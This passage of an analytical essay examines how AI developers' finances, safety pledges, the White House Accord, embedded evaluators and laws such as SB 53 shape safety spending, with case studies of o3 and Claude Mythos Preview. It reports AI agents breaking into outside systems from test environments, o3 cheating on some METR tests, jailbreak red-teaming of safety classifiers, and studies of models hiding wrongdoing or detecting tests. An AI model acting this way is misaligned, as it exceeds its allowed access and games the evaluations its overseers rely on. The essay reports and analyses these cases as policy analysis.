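Some investors seem willing to accept delay, or at least to risk it. People bought Anthropic's shares even though the shares gave them almost no power over the board and they had read that advanced AI might threaten humanity. The offer price was $83, above the $70 to $78 that the company had estimated two days before trading began. But most of those buyers probably bought the shares because they expected growth, and they hadn't yet seen safety work cost the company much. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated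 Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became expensive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that the company has already passed such tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had pointed to about $500 billion of compute deals, a team designing the company's own chips and heavy spending on faster AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and listed decisions that he considers costly to the company, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the model Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Only the Mythos delay closely resembles the choice a developer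 would face during the window.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the share sale. That is a fair point about priorities, but it applies less clearly to safety spending. The sale raised cash that could pay for months of delay, but it also brought in new shareholders who expect a return.

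### Reading a developer's accounts

The most useful comparison for a forecast is between the payments due in the next year and the developer's cash and revenue. A company with enough cash to cover two years of bills can afford to wait for a safety test, while one that needs next month's sales may not be able to. The headline total of $895.4 billion can overstate the pressure on Anthropic because it covers two decades and includes contracts the company can end, while the $69.8 billion can understate it because it leaves out any compute the company has yet to rent.

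Profit figures are harder to use. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted profit of about 15% of revenue, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares and the donation charges. Most of the net loss came from notes that convert into shares, which rose in value because investors thought the company was worth more. None of these figures directly measures how long the company's money will last.

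Ratios of revenue to spending need the same care. Kahn reports that Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. But its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion was about 1.35 times the $12.1 billion it spent on serving customers and on computing for research. The company must be using a narrower or more recent measure of spending.

Someone judging this pressure can also watch prices and margins together. If a developer cuts its list prices and its margin holds up, it has probably made its models cheaper to run. If the margin falls too, rivals may be forcing the cuts. Lower prices introduced with new models, along with discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. That looks like pressure from competitors, but the expensive short-term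 compute also lowered the margin, so the two figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

A developer loses less revenue from a delay if its customers are loyal. By September, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. That could mean they would wait for a safer model, or only that everyone was using more AI, in which case many might switch as soon as a rival had something better.

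Changes in wording between versions of a prospectus can show what a company's lawyers now consider likely enough to disclose. In November, for example, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. But lawyers also include remote dangers so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody warned them. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that these warnings are about what could happen to investors, with little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus may therefore omit a safety problem that never threatens revenue.

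### The share price around the pause

Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November 2026. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). What happened in the preceding days gives good reason not to conclude from this rise that investors reward caution.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, 19 November. The next morning, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported a 6% fall, while Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reported a fall of more than 10%. The two reports were published within half an hour of each other. Other AI companies' shares were falling too. The German report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) describes Anthropic's shares falling further the following Monday while many other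 AI shares rose. In December, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune that the shares had gone below the offer price within a week of the listing. Fortune put them about 45% above the offer price by 4 December.

A 7% move on one morning is unremarkable compared with swings like these. To estimate the effect of an announcement, financial economists usually work out how a share tends to move with the market and subtract that expected movement from the actual movement on the day. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the pause, so there was hardly any history to use.

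Traders may also have bought shares because of rumours in the industry over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, although the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them. Amodei's announcement included proposals for regulating the whole industry, which could help or hurt Anthropic compared with its rivals.

Even a clear rise in response to the pause would be weak evidence about the window, because Anthropic postponed training a future model while it went on selling the ones it had. A more informative case would be a developer that held back a finished model that customers were ready to buy, in a month with little other news. An observer could then compare its shares with those of other AI companies over several weeks, and see whether the directors kept to the delay if the price fell.

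## Testing whether a developer's safety promises would hold

A developer can try to protect its safety work from pressure by rivals and investors by promising in advance to do it. The largest developers have made such promises in charters, in published policies and, since September 2026, in a joint accord with the White House. A promise helps during the window only if it still binds the company when a rival is four months behind and each month of delay costs money. Five tests help to judge whether a promise would hold under those conditions.

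- Does the promise apply before release, while only the company uses the system?
- Does it state an amount or a date? Without one, it is hard to show that the company fell short.
- Who checks, and can they see enough to notice a breach?
- What lets the developer out? It might be a rival's conduct, the company's own judgement or the right to rewrite the promise.
- What does a breach cost, compared with what the company would gain from it?

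It matters whether a safety promise covers a system before release, because the system can do damage before anyone buys it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Older promises often focused on products. For example, the commitments that fifteen companies made to the Biden administration included testing before product release (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023).

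| Promise | Covers internal use? | Amount or date | Who checks | Way out | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018): help a rival close to success | Yes | Even odds of success within two years, as a typical trigger | OpenAI | OpenAI judges the rival | Reputation |
| OpenAI's compute pledge (2023) | Yes | 20% of compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Nobody outside | Vague wording | Reputation and staff |
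| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | In part | None for safety spending | Its own advisers and board | A rival's unsafe release | Mainly reputation |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023 to February 2026) | Yes | None for safety spending | Mostly its own staff and board | Rewriting the policy | Reputation |
| Anthropic's present policy | Yes, for the riskiest models | A risk report every 3 to 6 months | Outside reviewers in some cases | Losing a significant lead | Mainly reputation |
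| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | In part | None for safety spending | Mostly Google | Other developers not doing the same | Mainly reputation |
| White House Accord (2026) | Yes | Deadlines in December and January | An auditor the company hires | The accord is voluntary | No penalty |

### OpenAI's three promises

OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory with little to sell. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The promise might typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and the two organisations would work out the details at the time.

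Of the promises discussed here, this one would do the most to end a race. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is careful enough and how close it is, and it has a strong commercial reason to decide that the rival falls short. It has not announced any such agreement, although several competitors now have models about as capable as its own. Competition law could also make it hard for two leading developers to join forces.

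In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

The pledge was for 20% of the chips OpenAI had as of July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew fourfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the pledged chips would make up 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. The wording was also unclear about whether the team would have those chips throughout the pledge period or receive most of the computing near the end.

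Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI published no figures that would confirm or refute this, and it may have counted safety work by other teams. Outsiders learned of the reported shortfall only because people left and talked to a reporter. OpenAI received bad publicity and may have lost some researchers over the episode, but it faced no penalty.

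The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for severe risks such as biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. The policy also covers some agents that only OpenAI uses.

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. These are real limits, and a dangerous system that a rival kept private wouldn't trigger this exception. But OpenAI makes all these judgements itself, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

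Internal checks can fail when executives are in a hurry. Duball summarises a New York Times report based on company emails in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to the report, OpenAI staff raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack, and executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

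### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

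The pledge had some effect. When Anthropic (2026) announced the 2026 revision, it said the policy had made it build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. It also said it could do this at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic also changed the rules several times. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The October 2024 version of the rules let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover, according to its change log. Each change may have been sensible, but Anthropic could amend the promises it was supposed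 to keep.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second scenario, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protections before it continues.

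The lead condition would probably give little protection during the window. If rivals are less than four months behind, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that one of them will "soon" have a similar system, and the duty to delay would then never start. Even if it did start, it would last only as long as Anthropic's lead. Anthropic warned investors in November about faster progress, so these conditions may matter before long.

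The present policy is stronger on internal use. Anthropic must publish its analysis of a privately used model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as posing such risks. If the company kept a human-level system for internal use, outsiders could therefore get useful information about it long before the first sale.

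Making the system cheaper attracts less scrutiny. Under the February text, a new public model needs its own analysis between regular reports if it is significantly more capable than the models already covered. A distilled copy that did the same work for a tenth of the price might not need one, even though far more people would use it. If it didn't, it would appear in the next regular report, up to six months later.

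Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It used that freedom in November, when it delayed training its next model, so a company that removes its duty to pause may still do so. But predicting whether a company will use this freedom requires predicting what its directors will want at the time.

### Why developers make their promises conditional

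Anthropic's main reason is that no single developer controls the total danger. It argues that if one company paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. Gan found that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which gives their view some support.

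Google DeepMind had put a similar condition in writing by February 2025. Its Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic gives two further reasons. The first is that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a limit. For biological weapons, its models pass most of the quick tests, but an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. A company that can't establish for itself that a model is dangerous will struggle to persuade others to stop. The second reason is that some safeguards may be impossible without government help. Anthropic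 cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers wasn't yet possible.

Critics reply that competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and that the pledge was meant to withstand it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says many informed outsiders believe that the company broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything, and asked why anyone else would make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. An Anthropic board member defended the new policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to be free, and a safety pledge is meant to bind a developer for the same reason.

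When companies point to their rivals to justify racing, they can also all keep racing only because each expects the others to, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A promise to take more care if others do too can solve this problem. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is of this kind, and it could work if the companies can see what the others are doing. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses instead allow a company to do less when others do less.

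If one developer pauses capability research on its own, it may hand the lead to a careless rival. That is a serious argument against such a pause, but a weaker one when applied to the choice a developer faces during the window. A company that tests an expensive system for three months before selling it widely can keep developing the next one. Its rivals may gain customers, which would give them more money for chips, but they don't automatically gain a more able model. The company could also promise a minimum share of compute for safety, or a fixed testing period for the version it intends to sell, without giving up its place in the race.

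### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). They agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it. An independent board committee should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

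The monitoring starts during training, so the accord covers even a system that nobody outside the company can buy. The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

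The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish. A developer could hire one in the first month of a 16-month window and start selling the system before the auditor had reported anything. The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them, or accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main dangers. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave this gap.

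Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government announced no means of enforcing it. The task force that oversees it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but it has put some pressure on the companies. In October it told them to report incidents and warned that it wouldn't tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

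Even full compliance with the accord wouldn't determine how a company divides its effort. The accord sets no minimum for safety research and, as Gan notes, leaves each developer free to choose what share of its compute goes to capability research. It may help most indirectly, by making it harder for a director who has read an auditor's warning to claim later that nobody knew. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation but notes that the accord mentions possible future laws. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

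### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei's case for voluntary action doesn't depend on enforcement. He hopes that if a company behaves responsibly and still succeeds, its competitors will behave responsibly too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe version.

Amodei describes several ways a careful company could lead its rivals to adopt safer practices. Other companies can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Skilled people may prefer to work for a careful employer, so its rivals have to match its practices to recruit them. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure, and published risk analyses help the public judge all the companies. A careful company has more influence if it is in the lead, but Amodei acknowledges that staying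 in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

His most specific evidence comes from hiring. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and doesn't name the practices, so the claim is hard to check.

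The policies are easier to check. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies added classifiers against biological weapons. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments were also asking for such policies. Britain requested safety policies from developers before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

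The practices that spread were fairly cheap and made companies look good to recruits and governments. A firm promise to stop when safeguards fell behind was much more expensive, and its best-known supporter gave it up. The race to the top may therefore predict good behaviour best where the behaviour is visible and affordable. Three months of testing might qualify, since a company can announce it and its staff would notice if it were cut short. Outsiders can barely see what share of engineers work on safety instead of cost reduction unless companies publish it. Recruits can ask other employers for a figure like Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute.

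Amodei still rejects a full stop to AI development, which he considers infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead and the benefits of AI would come later. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he accepts much of the reasoning behind the window. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot from present models, and he believes that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

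### Evaluators inside the company

The same essay proposes that outside specialists, from an organisation such as METR, work inside a developer as embedded evaluators, with access like that of its employees. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, whether or not other developers did the same, and had started working with such evaluators by November.

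Evaluators working inside the company could notice things that a visiting auditor would miss. With access to internal records, they might see running costs fall even if the list price stayed the same. They could also tell whether a safety team received the chips it was promised. Such access would have let them check whether OpenAI was keeping its 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety research, instead of leaving people to argue about it.

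Evaluators can only verify what the company has promised. Amodei's list of their tasks doesn't include judging whether a developer spends enough on safety, and Anthropic has set no minimum for that spending. An evaluator might therefore record that most of the engineers had moved to cost reduction and still find no breach.

The developer also controls the evaluators' access and can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. Anthropic's policy sets stricter conditions for people who review its risk reports. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it for income. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request a review and approve the reviewer. Even so, reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving a report, but Anthropic's chief executive has usually approved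 it by then.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, including demanding records and ordering changes. But those powers don't guarantee success. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors had identified serious problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI evaluator without such powers would have to rely on the company's directors, the press or a government to act on a warning.

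Anthropic seems to recognise some of these gaps. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. A framework on the pace of AI development is due a month later, and Anthropic has promised to explain why if it decides not to publish the framework.

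### What the law already requires

Some of these voluntary practices now have legal force. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of leading models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must cover dangers from developers' internal use of their models, so a human-level system could come under the law well before its first sale. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of those dangers, normally every three months. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

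The law mostly requires a company to keep promises it wrote itself. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic does this by keeping its voluntary policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers legal requirements. Penalties for breaking a written promise may encourage companies to promise less.

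The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The hypothetical developer that lost $1 billion for each month of delay would lose $1 million in about 45 minutes. Reputational damage or a lawsuit that used the violation as evidence could cost far more. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer-fraud law over the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball. A successful claim would show that a developer can be liable for what its agents do during internal tests.

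New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act, which carries larger penalties, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3% fine would be about $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The hypothetical developer would lose as much in two months of delay, so the threat of a fine could change its decision. However, the Act applies less clearly to a model that a company uses only for its own research than to one it offers in Europe.

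The EU rules also come closest to governing how a company divides its effort. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the code, a company's management must oversee how it allocates staff, money and computing to the people responsible for managing serious risks, and the allocation must be appropriate to those risks. The code gives no percentage, so a regulator who thought 6% of research compute was too little would have to show why it was inappropriate for the particular model.

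SB 53 has no comparable requirement for computing or staff. A developer could comply fully while assigning nearly all its engineers to cutting costs, as long as its published framework hadn't promised otherwise. Several bills in Congress would add duties, but none has become law.

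## Checking the forecast against models that were costly at first

Neither the companies' promises nor the law settles how a developer would divide its effort during the window, so this section looks at what developers have done with costly models. No company is known to have had a human-level system that it couldn't sell widely solely because it cost too much to run, but three cases are close enough to compare. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 at a setting that cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected partners. By autumn 2026, both companies were using much stronger models internally that they hadn't released.

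| | o3 | Mythos Preview | Models held back in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for wide release | Just under four months from the preview | Nine weeks from the limited release | Still waiting at the end of November |
| Main reason given | Safety testing, then a change of product plans | Hacking ability | Safeguards not yet good enough |
| Price | Fell 80% eight weeks after release | Fell 60% at wide release | None, because they weren't on sale |

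### o3: on sale before the price fell

When OpenAI showed o3's scores on 20 December 2024, it invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. It released a smaller version, o3-mini, by the end of January as planned, and intended to release o3 shortly afterwards. But in February its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of selling it separately. He reversed that decision in early April, and OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, so safety testing explains only part of the wait.

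Some customers got a version of o3 much earlier, on 2 February, when OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that uses it to read web pages and write reports. At first only subscribers paying $200 a month could use Deep Research, up to 100 times a month, which resembles the first of Ord's price steps.

OpenAI did a fair amount of safety work before the April release. It rebuilt its safety training data and added a monitor for requests about biological weapons. In a simulated test, the monitor blocked 98.7% of the conversations that specialists had flagged as unsafe. OpenAI also let outside groups study the model's behavior. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% to 2% of its attempts at METR's tests.

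Testers got much less than the four months between o3's preview in December and its release in April. METR had access for three weeks, and the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days. One likely reason is that the version OpenAI meant to sell wasn't ready until late. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model differed from the one in the preview. The released model solved 53% of the puzzles at its medium setting, compared with 75.7% for the preview model at the cheaper setting tested in December. A safety team that had spent January studying the December model would have had to repeat much of its work in April.

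OpenAI initially charged $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for o3, a third less than for its previous reasoning model, o1. Ordinary customers didn't need the 1,024 attempts per puzzle that had made the December run so expensive. On 10 June, OpenAI cut the price to $2 and $8. It credited faster inference software and said the model was unchanged. ARC Prize repeated its tests and found no difference. Google was then selling a competing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for $1.25 and $10, which gave OpenAI another reason to charge less.

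OpenAI sold o3 widely for eight weeks before the large price cut, so it can't have been waiting for that saving before selling the model. This makes o3 weak evidence about how a developer behaves when cost prevents sales.

### Mythos Preview: fifteen weeks from staff use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It called the programme Project Glasswing and later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. It charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

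On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use at $10 and $50. It also released the same underlying model to the Glasswing partners under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and they could expect it to be about as good as the preview or somewhat better. The public therefore waited nine weeks longer than the partners and fifteen weeks longer than Anthropic's staff.

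Anthropic suspended both models later in June. Its first notices gave no reason. A later notice, on the page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, announced the lifting of export controls on Mythos 5 and the return of access for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. Government controls therefore seem to have caused the interruption, although the notice mentions only Mythos 5. This part of the delay shouldn't count as restraint by the developer.

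New versions followed in the autumn. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the price of $10 and $50. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the company also cut the charge for text the model had already processed by 75%. Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, starts at $8 and $40 and is still available only to vetted organisations.

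The preview may never have been too expensive to sell widely, since it seems to have been cheaper than people for at least some of the skilled work it could do. At the preview's price, one hour's pay for a $120-an-hour engineer would buy 960,000 output tokens, or roughly 700,000 words. Input tokens also cost money, and an agent may read the same input many times, but plenty of hour-long tasks need far less text than that. Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Even one engineer would cost about $40,000 for two months, enough to buy 320 million output tokens at the preview's price. This is a customer's story in a launch announcement, so it probably shows the model at its best.

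### What the safety work was for

Some of Anthropic's safety work on these models stopped customers from misusing them, which the company needed before it could sell to everyone. The rest examined how the models themselves behaved.

Fable 5's main misuse safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that checked for dangerous requests. When one flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Other classifiers checked for customers trying to distil Fable into a competing model. Anthropic said this was for safety, because somebody could release the copy without safeguards, but it also protected the company's business.

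The published results for the hacking classifiers were good. Fable made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in that test tried to get around the safeguards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, some disguised with 30 known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't rule such methods out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

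The company wanted to release Fable "both safely and quickly", and it did so by making the classifiers stricter than necessary. The classifiers sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, including harmless ones, though fewer than 5% of all sessions triggered any classifier. A developer in a hurry can cut testing or block more than it needs to. Overblocking inconveniences customers, but it is much safer than cutting testing where misuse is concerned.

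The strictness didn't last long, because it annoyed customers. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced interventions on medical and biological questions by 85% and on some users' cybersecurity work by roughly 60%. Better classifiers can reduce interventions without letting more dangerous requests through, but looser classifiers also reduce them, and we can't tell from the percentages alone which explains the drop.

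Anthropic began studying the model's conduct before anyone outside the company had access. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, recounts a 24-hour review before wide internal use. This was the company's first such review, and it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. One day is very short compared with the six weeks between internal use and the limited release, and the company later found problems in its own safety processes.

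The longer assessment takes up about 90 of the document's roughly 245 pages. Researchers looked for cheating in training, attempts to cover up wrongdoing and signs that the model detected it was being tested, partly by studying its internal workings. They concluded that, by essentially every available measure, the preview was the best-behaved model Anthropic had trained. Its rare bad actions worried them more than those of earlier models because it was so capable. They also warned that their methods could easily prove inadequate for significantly more advanced systems.

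Anthropic didn't need any of this research to sell to a few dozen security teams, so the research is good evidence that the company studies its models for reasons other than sales. It is less clear that the extra nine weeks produced much more research of this kind. Mythos 5 showed a low level of misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated tests in June, similar to that of Opus 4.8. When the company explained what had changed since April, it pointed to the misuse safeguards.

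### Was it the hacking or the serving cost?

Anthropic said it limited the release because the preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Criminals could have used that ability, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required the limited release. If that explanation is right, the company gave up sales that its own rules would have allowed.

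A leak in March suggests another reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes drafts of the announcement in which the company called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Fortune (2026), which first reported the leak, also reported that the draft described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic called the documents early drafts, but a company has little reason to invent a high serving cost in its own announcement.

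The events of June also fit the cost explanation. Anthropic charged less than half the preview's price for the general release, and it was still short of capacity. It included Fable in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers had to pay for their usage until the company had enough chips to include Fable again.

However, the same drafts also planned a slow release because of the hacking risk. Mythos 5 is the best evidence for separating that reason from serving cost. It had the same underlying model and list price as Fable 5, yet Anthropic kept it from the general public. Serving cost can't explain the restriction, because the only important difference between the two products was their safeguards. Mythos 5.2 is still restricted at $8 and $40. Anthropic clearly does hold back dangerous abilities that it could afford to sell.

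That doesn't settle why everyone else had to wait until June. If Anthropic wanted both good classifiers and a cheaper model, the release date would be whichever came later:

release date = max(date safeguards are ready, date serving is affordable).

If the classifiers were ready in May and the cheaper model in June, the safety work would have delayed nothing. If the cheaper model was ready in May and the classifiers in June, Anthropic gave up a month of sales for safety. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, attributes the timing largely to greater confidence in the safeguards. Penn was in a position to know, but was also promoting a product, just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares.

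Most plausibly, misuse was reason enough to restrict the preview, and the high serving cost made the restriction easier to accept. As the earlier argument about scarcity would predict, Anthropic postponed the wide launch and used the time both to build the safeguards it needed and to cut costs. We therefore can't tell from this case how much revenue the company would have given up if the model had been cheap to serve from the start.

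### Why one price cut isn't a yearly rate

Between 7 April and 9 June, the price fell from $25 and $125 to $10 and $50, a factor of 2.5 in 63 days. It is tempting to convert that into a yearly rate, *r*:

*r* = 2.5^(365/63) ≈ 200.

At that rate, a system costing 20 times the human wage would break even in under seven months. But this result depends almost entirely on the dates chosen. Between 9 June and 1 September, the base price didn't change, which gives *r* = 1 and a window that never closes. From 7 April to the end of November, with the price of Mythos 5.2 as the end point, *r* is about 6 and the window lasts about 20 months. The same calculation for o3 in its first eight weeks on sale gives a factor of more than 40,000. Prices change in steps, so a period that begins just before a step and ends just after it will always make the decline look very fast.

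Anthropic may also have priced the preview high to limit demand from its partners, or priced Fable low to win customers before its share sale. It could have done either without its costs changing. Input and output prices fell by exactly the same proportion, which looks more like a pricing decision than a direct reflection of two different costs.

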